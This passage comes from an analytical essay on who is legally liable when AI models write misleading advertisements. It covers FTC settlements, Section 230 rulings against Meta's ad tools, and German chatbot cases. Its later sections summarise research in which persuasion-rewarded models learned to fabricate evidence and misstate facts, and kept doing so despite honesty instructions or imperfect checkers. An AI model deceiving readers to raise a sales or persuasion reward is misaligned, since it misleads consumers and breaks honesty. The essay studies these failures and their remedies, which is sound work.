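|---|---|---|
| The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The FTC had not alleged that Rytr itself created any | Possible, if the model invents a claim and the advertiser runs it |
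| The product is inherently deceptive | No, since people could use it for honest reviews | No, since it can also write accurate advertisements |
| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law | The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any unlawful use | Possible, if the supplier's records show false claims running |

The purifier example avoids the main weakness of the Rytr case, because the platform ran the advertisement itself and has a record of everyone who saw it. Holyoak's reasons for attributing the text to the user are also weaker here, because the maker never asked for an endorsement, although it chose to publish this one.

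Ferguson's comparison with pencils also fits this tool less well, because a pencil doesn't suggest what to write and training on clicks changes which claims a model suggests. His knowledge requirement would still protect a supplier that had no reason to expect false claims. But he quotes a 1999 FTC statement that whoever originates a false claim is liable if it has "reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". A supplier that found frequent fabrication in its own tests would have such a reason.

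For now, the FTC seems more interested in the people who publish false text. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) notes that the agency also wrote to companies to remind them of its rule against fake reviews. The reversal doesn't bind the states, and a future FTC could take a different view.

### The platform's immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms a defence that advertisers lack. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This blocks many civil claims over users' advertisements, but not federal criminal prosecutions.

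A service loses this protection for content that it is even partly responsible for creating or developing. Federal courts in California and other western states interpret that as contributing materially to what makes the content unlawful. Courts developed this test before generative AI, and several people whom scammers impersonated or defrauded have since asked courts to apply it to Meta's advertising tools.

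In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), an Australian mining magnate sued Meta over cryptocurrency advertisements in which scammers impersonated him. He alleged that Meta determined how the finished advertisements looked and offered AI tools to optimise them. The judge let the suit continue because he saw a factual dispute about Meta's role, according to a later opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

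On March 24, 2026, another California judge, Richard Seeborg, decided two similar cases in opposite ways. In both, scammers used fake endorsements to promote a cheap stock. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped write the advertisements. Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect "that degree of participation".

Tushnet describes an experiment that influenced Seeborg. A Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool to write an advertisement for people interested in making 10% a week. The tool repeated that offer and added its own, such as a promise to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool wouldn't have written such lines without the scammers' prompting, but still considered them Meta's creation.

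In *Suddeth v. Meta*, two financial advisers whose likenesses the scammers had used complained that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to more people. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because the scammers alone had chosen the false content. He considered the distribution tools neutral in themselves, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026). The advisers amended their complaint but now concede that the impersonation took place only in private WhatsApp groups. Meta calls that concession "fatal", according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

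Under the two rulings, a platform's immunity can depend on how it uses click data. The platform may lose immunity if a model it trained on clicks generates a false endorsement, but it keeps immunity if the purifier's maker invents the endorsement and the platform shows it to more people because it gets clicks, even though the reader is just as misled.

The purifier example is in one way a stronger case against the platform than *Bouck*, where scammers wanted fraudulent advertisements and Meta's tool elaborated on them. The purifier's maker submitted an honest sentence, and the model added the only false claim. The platform's best defense is that the maker read the claim and chose to run it.

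European law distinguishes less sharply between writing a text and promoting it. Platforms in the EU also have some immunity for what users post, but in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) the Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose that immunity by optimising the presentation of sellers' offers or by promoting them. A European court could therefore hold a platform responsible for its part in promoting the endorsement, even if the maker wrote all of it.

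### Losing immunity is not losing the case

The investors in *Bouck* got past Section 230, but in June 2026 Seeborg dismissed their suit under a 1998 statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. Goldman explains that the investors' own argument led to this result, because if Meta had helped write the false statements, they were suing over misstatements that had led them to buy shares. In July a second judge dismissed two related suits for the same reason. Because the statute concerns securities, it would not affect a claim about an air purifier.

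The investors also had to show that Meta knew about the fraud. Seeborg found this plausible because the advertisements had passed through Meta's review system and were "facially ridiculous". One promised daily returns of 30% to 40%. Meta replied that software had done the reviewing. Seeborg called this answer "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman criticises him for barely considering when a machine can be said to know something. Tushnet objects that the ruling penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. The ruling would do little for the purifier's customer, because an endorsement by allergy specialists doesn't look absurd.

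Public authorities have since brought cases under consumer protection law. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that Meta materially contributes to scam advertisements through its AI tools. It cites the Reuters journalist, who decided not to post the tool's versions because they were more misleading than his own drafts.

Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026 over scam advertisements. One of the state's examples promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. The state is asking for civil penalties, refunds and Meta's profits from such advertisements. Meta has called the Reuters reporting behind much of the complaint selective and says it fights fraud aggressively.

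Appeals courts may take years to settle how Section 230 applies to AI-written advertisements. *Bouck* was an early ruling in which Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that it doesn't bind other courts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in a different case that Meta could not immediately appeal the rejection of a Section 230 defence. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that companies must wait until the trial court has finished with the case.

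### The developer of the underlying model

Meta develops the model, supplies the tool and runs the platform. In other cases, a start-up might license a general-purpose model, train it further on click data and sell the result to advertisers. The start-up would then have chosen the training reward, and the original developer might not know that the model writes advertisements.

Developers' standard terms usually make customers responsible for checking outputs and disclaim any promise that the outputs are accurate. These terms can determine which company ultimately pays, but they don't bind the FTC or a misled consumer who never agreed to them. If an advertiser has to refund its customers, its contract may prevent it from recovering the money from the developer.

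The EU's revised Product Liability Directive creates a new way to hold developers liable, but not for most misleading advertising. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the purifier's buyer couldn't use it to recover the $200.

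Suppose instead that the advertisement claims the purifier can replace an inhaler, and a reader with asthma stops using hers and is hospitalized. The directive covers her kind of injury, but she would still have to show that a defective product caused it. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

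A developer would argue that an advertisement its model wrote is like that article. The injured reader could answer that the defective product is the model rather than the text, and that the model can write the same dangerous claim again for other advertisers. No court has yet decided the question. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

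### Who should answer, the publisher or whoever set the reward?

The main argument for holding the advertiser responsible is that it knows the product. The purifier's maker can easily tell that no specialist has recommended the purifier, whereas the platform would have to investigate. The advertiser also makes the final decision to publish. If it could escape liability by accepting a model's suggestion instead of writing the claim itself, dishonest sellers would have a strong incentive to use models to generate false claims.

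But an advertiser sees too few texts to notice what training has done to the model. If training raised misrepresentation as much as it did in El and Zou's experiment, a test the size of Meta's would produce about 2,050 extra misleading versions, or one for every 17 advertisers. Almost no advertiser would have reason to suspect a pattern. The platform could find it by checking a sample and correct it for everyone by changing the reward.

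Publisher liability also fails when nobody can find the publisher. Rhode Island alleges that an advertiser banned by Meta can return as soon as it has a new email address or phone number. People in the United States reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media, according to FTC figures in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. If victims can't recover their losses from the scammers or the platform, they or their banks bear them.

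But a company that sets a reward can't check every fact about every product. If it were liable for any false sentence its tool produced, it might stop offering the tool to small businesses, or block the tool from writing about health. Ferguson raised a similar concern about Rytr, warning that broad liability could turn "honest innovators into lawbreakers".

One compromise would be to hold the platform responsible for claims that its model added, such as the endorsement, and the advertiser responsible for everything it submitted or approved. Both would be liable for the endorsement, so each would have a reason to catch it. The platform can identify added claims by comparing each suggestion with what the advertiser typed, without knowing anything else about the product. The reasoning in *Bouck* lends some support to this approach, since Seeborg relied on the language that Meta's tool had added.

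Liability for half-truths would be harder to divide this way. If the maker gives the tool both the 99% figure from the test chamber and the 40% figure from the bedroom, and the model uses only the first, the model has added no claim of its own. The maker is still well placed to notice the omission because it knows both figures, but only the platform can discover that its model also drops the less attractive figure for thousands of other products.

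## What does the enforcement record show?

Both the purifier's maker and the platform could in theory be liable for the invented endorsement, but the FTC has brought nearly all of its AI cases over false claims that companies made about their own AI products. The table lists six settlements.

| Company | What it claimed | Payment | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv (2024) | Its scanners would detect all weapons | None | Some schools may cancel their contracts |
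| IntelliVision (2025) | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | None | No misleading claims about accuracy |
| DoNotPay (2025) | Its chatbot could replace a human lawyer | $193,000 | Must tell past subscribers about the settlement |
| Workado (2025) | It could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy | None | Must email customers and file four yearly reports |
| Air AI (2026) | Buyers were likely to earn substantial sums | $50,000 | Ban on selling business opportunities |
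| Cox Media Group and two other firms (2026) | Their AI service used overheard conversations to target advertisements | $930,000 | No misleading claims about their marketing services |

Several of these cases are ordinary disputes about whether a product works. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had hired no lawyers to check it. Workado's detector was right only 53% of the time in independent tests on general text, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025). The FTC said an Evolv scanner had reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student.

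The "AI" in the Cox case may not have existed. According to the FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone, and the firms were reselling data brokers' email lists at a large markup (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

Other cases concern promises of income. The FTC accused the operators of FBA Machine of guaranteeing earnings from online shops run with AI software and taking more than $15 million from customers. DiResta reports that the proposed settlement includes a $15.7 million judgment, part of which the operators would not have to pay. According to the FTC, the owner of a similar scheme, Ecommerce Empire Builders, agreed in May 2025 to be banned from selling business opportunities and to hand over assets for refunds.

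Two of the cases in the table involved claims about training data. IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces, which the FTC alleged was untrue. Workado said it had developed its detector with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The FTC could use the same approach against a company that lied about its training reward, but none of the companies in the table had made a claim about its reward.

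The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering doesn't add a precedent. BCLP notes that the proposal's only example of actual enforcement concerned claims that an AI tool could replace human customer service staff.

### Cases about what a model wrote

The clearest ruling on a model's own misleading text comes from Germany. Two doctors, known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, run a cosmetic treatment company. Its website's chatbot told users that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A consumer organisation sued. Nobody disputed that the chatbot's claim was false, according to another law firm, CMS.

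In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. The Swiss law firm MME (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own misleading commercial acts because the chatbot was part of the business, not a third party. Training the chatbot only on accurate data would not have changed the outcome. As in the UPC case over a wrong date, the company could be liable without being at fault.

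The Hamm case didn't involve a persuasion reward. A chatbot might inflate its owner's qualifications because its training rewarded bookings, or because it made a mistake. The court didn't need to know which, so its ruling gives a company reason to check its chatbot's answers but doesn't restrict how the company trains the chatbot.

A second German case involved false text outside advertising. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that on May 28, 2026, a Munich court prohibited Google from repeating false claims about two publishers, which had appeared in its AI-written search summaries. Google could be fined up to $285,000 if it disobeys, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. The ruling could still be appealed when DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) appeared in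 June.

American states have begun to sue over chatbots too. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over "Emilie", a user-created character. According to the law firm Dechert, the state alleges that Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. Pennsylvania accused the company of practising medicine unlawfully, not of false advertising, although the alleged conduct looks like a textbook misrepresentation. Kentucky had already sued the same company, and its Attorney General does allege unfair and deceptive practices. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes that suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

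No regulator or court appears to have ruled that a company broke advertising law by rewarding a model for clicks, sales or changed beliefs. The closest American cases about AI-written advertisements are Santa Clara County's unresolved suit over Meta's advertising tools and the FTC's case against Rytr, which the agency reversed.

The FTC may be starting to address that question through a different rule. In September 2026, it asked for comments on whether to extend its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies to cover platforms' role in such scams (FTC, 2026). In its notice, the FTC complained that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not those parties are legitimate (quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026). When the FTC adopted the rule in 2024, it declined to extend it beyond the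 impersonators themselves, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*.

A new rule could expose platforms to civil penalties for some kinds of optimisation. But Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) reports that the FTC proposed no specific wording. The FTC's notice also concerns impersonation, not false product claims in general.

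### Orders to stop and orders to correct

The FTC's basic remedy is an order to stop, which costs a company little for past violations but makes later ones much more expensive. FTC administrative orders usually last 20 years, and a company that breaks one can owe a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the order.

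If an order forbids unsupported health claims and a company keeps using the same model that writes them, each new claim could be a violation. Techdirt calls DoNotPay's $193,000 payment "small potatoes" for a company that had raised over $25 million, but notes that companies often get into serious trouble by breaking the orders they agreed to.

An order to stop a deceptive ad doesn't correct the false beliefs customers already hold, so the FTC can also order corrective advertising. Listerine's maker had promoted the mouthwash for decades as a protection against colds. In *Warner-Lambert Co. v. FTC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit upheld an FTC order requiring future advertisements to state that Listerine "will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity". The company had to include the sentence until it had spent about $10 million on advertising, its average yearly budget over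 the previous decade.

The court accepted this remedy because the old advertisements had helped create a false belief that would outlast them. That is easier to show for one slogan repeated for decades than for thousands of different texts that each reached a few people. But a platform that knows who saw each text could send corrections only to those people. DoNotPay and Workado had to contact their customers in a similar way, though the notices were about the settlements.

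### Why refunds became harder to get

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction. For decades, courts also used it to make companies repay their customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the section does not authorise this. The decision overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lending business.

The FTC can still go straight to court for refunds if a company has broken a trade regulation rule or certain statutes. Otherwise it must first get a final order in its own administrative proceedings and then sue for the money in federal court, as DLA Piper (2026) explains in discussing the Cox case.

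The FTC's route to refunds therefore depends on which falsehood the model writes. If the model invents a satisfied customer, the testimonial breaks the rule against fake testimonials, and the FTC can sue for refunds at once. If it writes that a plastic watch case is silicone, the FTC will probably need both steps.

Companies can also agree to pay, as the three firms in the Cox case did, which spared the FTC a second lawsuit. Much larger sums come from cases that have little to do with AI. In October 2026, the FTC began sending more than $15.8 million to customers of Cleo AI, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026). Despite the company's name, the case was about cash advances and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Newsroom America also reports that a month later, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over broken shipping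 promises, suppressed reviews and other practices.

The FTC can also collect only what a defendant can pay. The proposed order against Air AI sets the company's liability at $18 million, but the FTC agreed to accept $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total, because the company and its operators could not afford the full amount.

### Could the FTC order a company to delete its model?

The FTC has required several companies to delete models as well as data:

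- Everalbum (2021) ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' images.
- WW International (2022), formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. It paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy any models or algorithms built with the data.
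- Rite Aid (2023), a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the images and any algorithms derived from them, and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

All three companies settled, so no court tested whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that contested it. The Supreme Court has held that an FTC order must be reasonably related to the unlawful practice. That relation was clear in the first two cases, because the companies had built models from data they should not have had.

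A model trained on clicks is harder to fit into this pattern, because clicks are usually lawful to collect and the harm comes from how the company scored them. The FTC could argue that if false advertisements produced the clicks, the company obtained its training data by deceiving people. The company would reply that most of its data came from honest advertisements. That might not save the model, since the influence of some clicks is hard to remove without affecting the rest.

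The Rite Aid case suggests another argument for deleting a model, because the FTC objected mainly to what the system did to customers. If a company could not stop its sales model from inventing endorsements, deleting the model would directly end the practice. But a court might prefer a milder order, such as requiring the company to check every text before publication.

To be effective, a deletion order would also have to cover the reward model and forbid the company to train on the same reward again. Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, and the company probably still has a copy of it. Deleting only the trained version would be a modest punishment, because the company would lose the persuasion training but not the far more expensive pretraining. If it also kept the reward model, it could repeat the training and get much the same result.

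The current FTC seems unlikely to issue such an order. DiResta says the agency avoids restricting AI tools themselves but still pursues false claims about them.

### Fines and automated monitoring in the United Kingdom

Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher, and order it to compensate customers. The company can appeal to a court.

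The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. The British regulator can, and it opened its first eight investigations under this new power in November 2025. They concerned online prices and sales pressure, not text written by models.

The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body that polices British advertisements, can't issue fines but looks at far more material. Its automated system collects online advertisements and uses machine learning to flag likely rule-breakers for staff to examine. It reported scanning 28 million advertisements in 2024. Advertisers changed or withdrew 33,903 that year, 94% of them as a result of the authority's proactive work with the system rather than complaints.

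This kind of monitoring suits a model that writes thousands of public advertisements. It can't cover a chatbot's private conversations, and it would be poor at detecting a false impression that depends on facts the advertiser left out, such as how well the purifier performs in a real bedroom.

### When does a penalty deter?

A company that cares only about money will be deterred if the chance of being penalised, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain:

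*p* × *S* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance, *S* the penalty and *G* the gain. The numbers that follow are invented to show how this works.

Suppose a misleading advertisement sells 10,000 extra air purifiers at $200 each. The company makes $50 on each, so it gains $500,000. Suppose also that the FTC has a 40% chance of noticing the advertisement and, if it does, a 50% chance of winning a case against the company. The chance of a penalty is then 20%, so the penalty must exceed $2.5 million to deter the company. Refunding the 10,000 buyers in full would cost $2 million, which isn't quite enough.

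Now suppose a model writes 10,000 misleading versions, each seen by 1,000 people, and sales are the same. If one viewer in 500,000 complains, the regulator receives about 20 complaints in both cases. All 20 complaints about the single advertisement concern the same words, but those about the model's versions probably concern 20 different texts, so each looks like an isolated mistake.

Suppose the chance of noticing therefore falls to 2%, while the company's stored records raise the chance of winning to 90%. The chance of both is then 1.8%, so the penalty must exceed about $28 million to deter. The table shows each remedy's average cost to the company, which must exceed $500,000 to deter.

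| Remedy | One advertisement, 20% chance | 10,000 versions, 1.8% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | $0 | $0 |
| Refunds of $2 million | $400,000 | $36,000 |
| Fine of 10% of a $40 million turnover | $800,000 | $72,000 |
| Civil penalty of $53,088 for each version | about $10,600 | about $9.6 million |

The first row ignores legal costs and lost future sales, which would deter some companies. A well-known brand also risks its reputation.

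Only the last remedy becomes stronger when the company splits its advertisement into many versions, because each version can count as a separate violation. But it is available only if the company has broken a rule or an existing order, and courts rarely impose the maximum. They must consider the company's culpability and ability to pay, among other things. In the DISH telemarketing case, the trial court found more than 65 million violations and imposed a $280 million penalty, or about $4.30 per violation. At that rate, 10,000 versions would cost the purifier company about $43,000, even if it were certain to be caught.

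### Records that could make a case easier

The drop from 40% to 2% is the least certain figure in this example. A platform that trains a model on clicks stores each text, the number of people who saw it and the number of clicks it received. Once the FTC has a reason to investigate, it can demand those records and search every version at once. It could never do that with what door-to-door encyclopedia sellers told their customers.

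The agency could read a random sample of a company's texts instead of all of them. If 2.6% of the texts were misleading, a sample of 500 would contain about 13 misleading ones, enough to show a pattern. The click data and training logs could also help prove that the false claims were material and that the company knew about them.

Better evidence does little if the regulator rarely notices campaigns. In the example, even winning every case would raise the overall chance of a penalty only from 1.8% to 2%. But if automated monitoring raised the chance of noticing a campaign to about 22%, then with the records the overall chance of a penalty would return to 20%. The regulator could then deter just as well as before while noticing far fewer campaigns.

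All of this depends on the company keeping its records. The FTC says its order against Workado requires the company to keep the evidence for its claims about its detector. A similar order against a company that uses a language model for sales could require it to keep the model's texts, the scores they received and the reward formula.

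## Can the legal tests be built into training?

A company training a sales model can apply the legal tests to every draft the model writes if it can turn each test into something a program can calculate. In the table, "established practice" means that existing sales systems already use some version of the measure.

| Legal test | Version for training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiation | A fixed file of permitted facts. A draft loses reward for any claim the file doesn't support. | Established practice, but incomplete |
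| Net impression | A survey-style question. Readers see the whole text, then say what they believe about the product. | Proposal, tested on simulated listeners |
| Materiality | A weight that makes errors cost more when they change what people choose | Proposal |
| Vulnerable audiences | A worst-group measure, which scores a draft by the group it misleads most | Proposal |
| Omissions | A list of facts the text must include | Proposal |
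| Reasonable consumer | A judgement on whether a misled reader was being reasonable | No workable measure |
| Unfair pressure | A prediction of whether the text will cause substantial injury | No workable measure |

### A fixed file of facts

Substantiation is the easiest test to build into training, because a company can keep a file of what it can prove. The air purifier's file would contain four facts, each linked to a test report. A checker, usually a second language model, would compare every claim in a draft with the file.

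Existing sales systems do only part of this. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Alibaba's travel platform Fliggy uses to call hotel managers and ask them to lower their room prices. In a test on 9,653 real conversations, managers agreed to 25.3% of the model's requests, compared with 19.3% for the older system.

The reward in training had three parts. A reward model, fitted to 6,632 examples, gave each reply its main score. A second language model deducted points for faults, such as 20 for offering services outside the job and 30 for treating silence as consent. Simple text rules caught problems such as garbled formatting. The deductions reduced the main score by a percentage, so a reply with a main score of 2 and a 20-point deduction ended up with 1.6, which is still higher than a faultless reply with a score of 1.5.

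The model's instructions forbid it to fabricate anything and state that its only information is the current price and the target price. Yet in one reply that Zeng and colleagues praise as better than the reference answer, the model tells a hotel that several nearby competitors have already cut their prices. A preferred reply in the training examples makes a similar claim. These claims may be true, and the published instructions leave out confidential details. But none of the published scoring rules checks whether such claims are true, and a reward model fitted to these examples could favour them even when they are false.

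*AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin et al., 2026) uses a library of pre-verified scripts for telemarketing calls. At each turn, the system finds a script that suits what the customer just said and adds it to the model's instructions. The training reward depends partly on how closely a reply resembles an expert's, with no separate check of whether the reply is true. Resemblance is a poor substitute for that check, because "removed 99% of pollen in a test chamber" and "removed 99% of pollen in a bedroom" are almost the same sentence, yet the first can be true when the second is false.

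GPT-4 gave the finished system's answers to customers' objections only 4.65 out of 10 for factual correctness, up from 3.92 for the original model's. Thirty sales professionals strongly preferred the finished system, but they were judging persuasiveness and professionalism.

### Measuring what the reader ends up believing

A file of facts can't catch a pitch that misleads through true sentences, so the company also has to measure what readers believe.

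Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a way to do this. One of their tasks is the house viewing that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. A separate model estimates what the buyer believes about five features of the house. The researchers add up the gaps between these beliefs and the facts, then calculate:

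(total gap after the conversation − total gap before) / number of messages from the seller

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the purifier clears 99% of a bedroom's pollen in an hour, and one message raises that to 80%. The claim is false, so the gap between the reader's belief and the truth has grown from 0.3 to 0.8. The message scores 0.5, even if every sentence in it is true.

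The belief measure matches human judgement fairly well. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated more strongly with the belief measure (0.79) than with a simple count of false statements (0.61). This supports the FTC's practice of judging the whole advertisement.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure as a reward, training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to leave buyers better informed. Its deception score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard chat version of Llama, a reduction of 77.6%. That percentage depends partly on how the researchers rescaled the measure. The original is negative when a buyer ends up closer to the truth, and they converted it to run from 0 to 1.

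The trained model was also less successful at the sales task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. Honesty may not explain all of that loss, because a model trained only for success, with a different algorithm, also scored 0.40. A simpler method, training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, did better on the task. That model scored 0.52, the same as before training, and its deception score was 0.25.

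The measure would need two changes to match the law. First, the company could count only the facts on which readers became less accurate, because true statements can currently offset a misleading one. If a pitch corrects the reader's beliefs about the purifier's size, noise and laboratory result by 0.2 each, and misleads the reader about the bedroom by 0.5, its total is −0.1 and the pitch looks honest. Under Section 5, the misleading claim would be enough to make the pitch deceptive.

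The other change is in how silence is scored. A seller who never mentions the $160 filters leaves the reader's beliefs about them unchanged, and so scores zero. That fits the FTC's view that a pure omission isn't deceptive, but European law may require the seller to mention running costs. For a European market, the company could score how far readers' beliefs are from the truth at the end, regardless of what they believed beforehand.

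Simulated readers may also be too well informed. The shoppers in Kraft's case didn't know that making cheese removes some of the milk's calcium. A language model may well have learned this in training, in which case the commercial wouldn't mislead it and would get a good score.

### Weights, groups and required facts

The company could set materiality weights experimentally, by correcting one belief at a time and measuring how many shoppers changed their minds about buying. If correcting the bedroom figure changed 8% of decisions and correcting the purifier's width changed 0.1%, an error about the bedroom would count 80 times as much as one about the width. Health and safety claims would need a high minimum weight whatever the results, because the FTC presumes they are material.

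A worst-group measure would score the inhaler advertisement by the share of readers with severe asthma whom it misled (40%), not the share of all readers (2%). Wei and colleagues take a step towards this by reporting results separately for neutral and stubborn listeners. However, their listeners differed in scepticism, not vulnerability, and no training run used the worse of the two results as its score. The measure is also unreliable when groups are small. With 20 readers in each group, one confused person changes a group's result by five percentage points, so a group may score worst by chance.

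A program can easily check each pitch for required facts, such as the 40% bedroom figure. But a model could learn to put the figure where few people will read it, as Kraft did with its small print. The company training the model would still have to ask readers what they believed.

The tests in the last two rows of the table are hard to measure, for different reasons. A survey can count the readers who were misled, but whether they were reasonable is partly a judgement about how much protection people deserve. A cautious company could avoid that question by rejecting any draft that misleads at least 10% of its readers, the lower of the two figures in the Firestone case. There is no similar shortcut for unfair pressure, because the injury depends on who reads the message and what happens to them afterwards.

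### Which remedies lasted?

Wei and colleagues tested three kinds of remedy on the models that had learned to fabricate evidence in court.

The first was guidance, which meant giving the models definitions of 31 acceptable persuasion tactics and 11 forbidden ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of different forbidden tactics per game by 6% for the model with 4 billion parameters and 14% for the one with 8 billion. Some models also learned to imitate 614 games with no forbidden tactics. When GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model, had written these examples, the reductions were 45% and 16%, respectively.

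Once the researchers began rewarding the models only for changing the listener's belief, the models largely went back to forbidden tactics within 100 training steps. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4 mini still used fewer than the others. A company that writes "be honest" in its instructions and then rewards sales should expect a similar result.

The second remedy changed the reward itself:

reward = change in belief + small formatting bonus − 0.3 × number of different forbidden tactics used

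After 200 steps with this penalty, use of forbidden tactics had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. For models that had first learned from GPT-5.4 mini's clean examples, it fell by 72% and 60%.

The penalty limited how persuasive the models became. Training on belief alone increased the average change in belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. With the penalty, the increases were 27% and 26%. Starting from the stronger model's examples as well raised them to 31% and 49%, so that combination was better on both counts.

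Distortive tactics, which misstate facts, were harder to remove than coercive ones, which apply pressure. This may be because a prosecutor can drop "I urge you to update your belief" without losing any of the argument, while dropping an invented witness removes part of the case. This is a problem under advertising law, which most clearly forbids distortive tactics.

The third remedy was to train the models to recognise fabrications. They learned to do this almost perfectly but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Models trained with the penalty, by contrast, fabricated less but did not become much better at spotting fabrications. A model's ability to identify a false claim is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid making one.

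### A penalty puts a price on lying

With a penalty of 0.3 per lie, the model still gains from any lie that raises the listener's belief by more than 0.3. If the checker catches only 60% of lies, the average penalty falls to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the model gains from any lie that raises belief by more than 0.18.

Wei and colleagues' penalty also depends only on whether a tactic appears in a game, not on how often. Once the prosecutor has invented a witness, inventing a document as well does not increase the penalty. A company could fix this by penalizing each false claim.

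Under the law, a misleading and material claim is unlawful however much it increases sales, and a large effect on sales helps to prove that the claim was material. A flat penalty in training has nearly the opposite effect, because it removes the weak lies and leaves the most persuasive ones.

Raising the penalty would help. The stubborn listener starts at 10%, so no lie can raise its belief by more than 0.9. With a checker that catches 60% of lies, a penalty of 1.5 would take an average of 0.9 from each lie, enough to cancel even the largest gain. But the higher penalty would also apply to honest drafts that the checker flagged by mistake. If it flagged 10% of them, honest drafts would lose an average of 0.15 each, half the gain from a draft that honestly raised belief by 0.3.

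### A filter that rejects the whole draft

A hard filter is closer to the legal rule. It gives a draft the full persuasion reward if the draft passes the check and no reward if it fails, however persuasive it is.

Suppose an honest draft raises belief by 0.3 and a false one raises it by 0.8. The table shows the average reward for each.

| Rule | Honest draft | False draft |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.30 | 0.80 |
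| Penalty of 0.3, all lies caught | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.3, 60% caught | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Filter, all lies caught | 0.30 | 0 |
| Filter, 60% caught | 0.30 | 0.32 |

With a perfect checker, the filter removes the incentive to lie, but the penalty doesn't. If the checker catches only 60% of lies, the false draft still scores slightly higher on average under the filter. The checker would have to catch more than 62.5% of lies for the honest draft to score higher.

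The best evidence on filters comes from training models to answer questions accurately. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had a checker compare each answer with documents from the web. The reward was 1 if the checker found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. This training mostly stopped a model with 8 billion parameters from making claims it was likely to get wrong. In its biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

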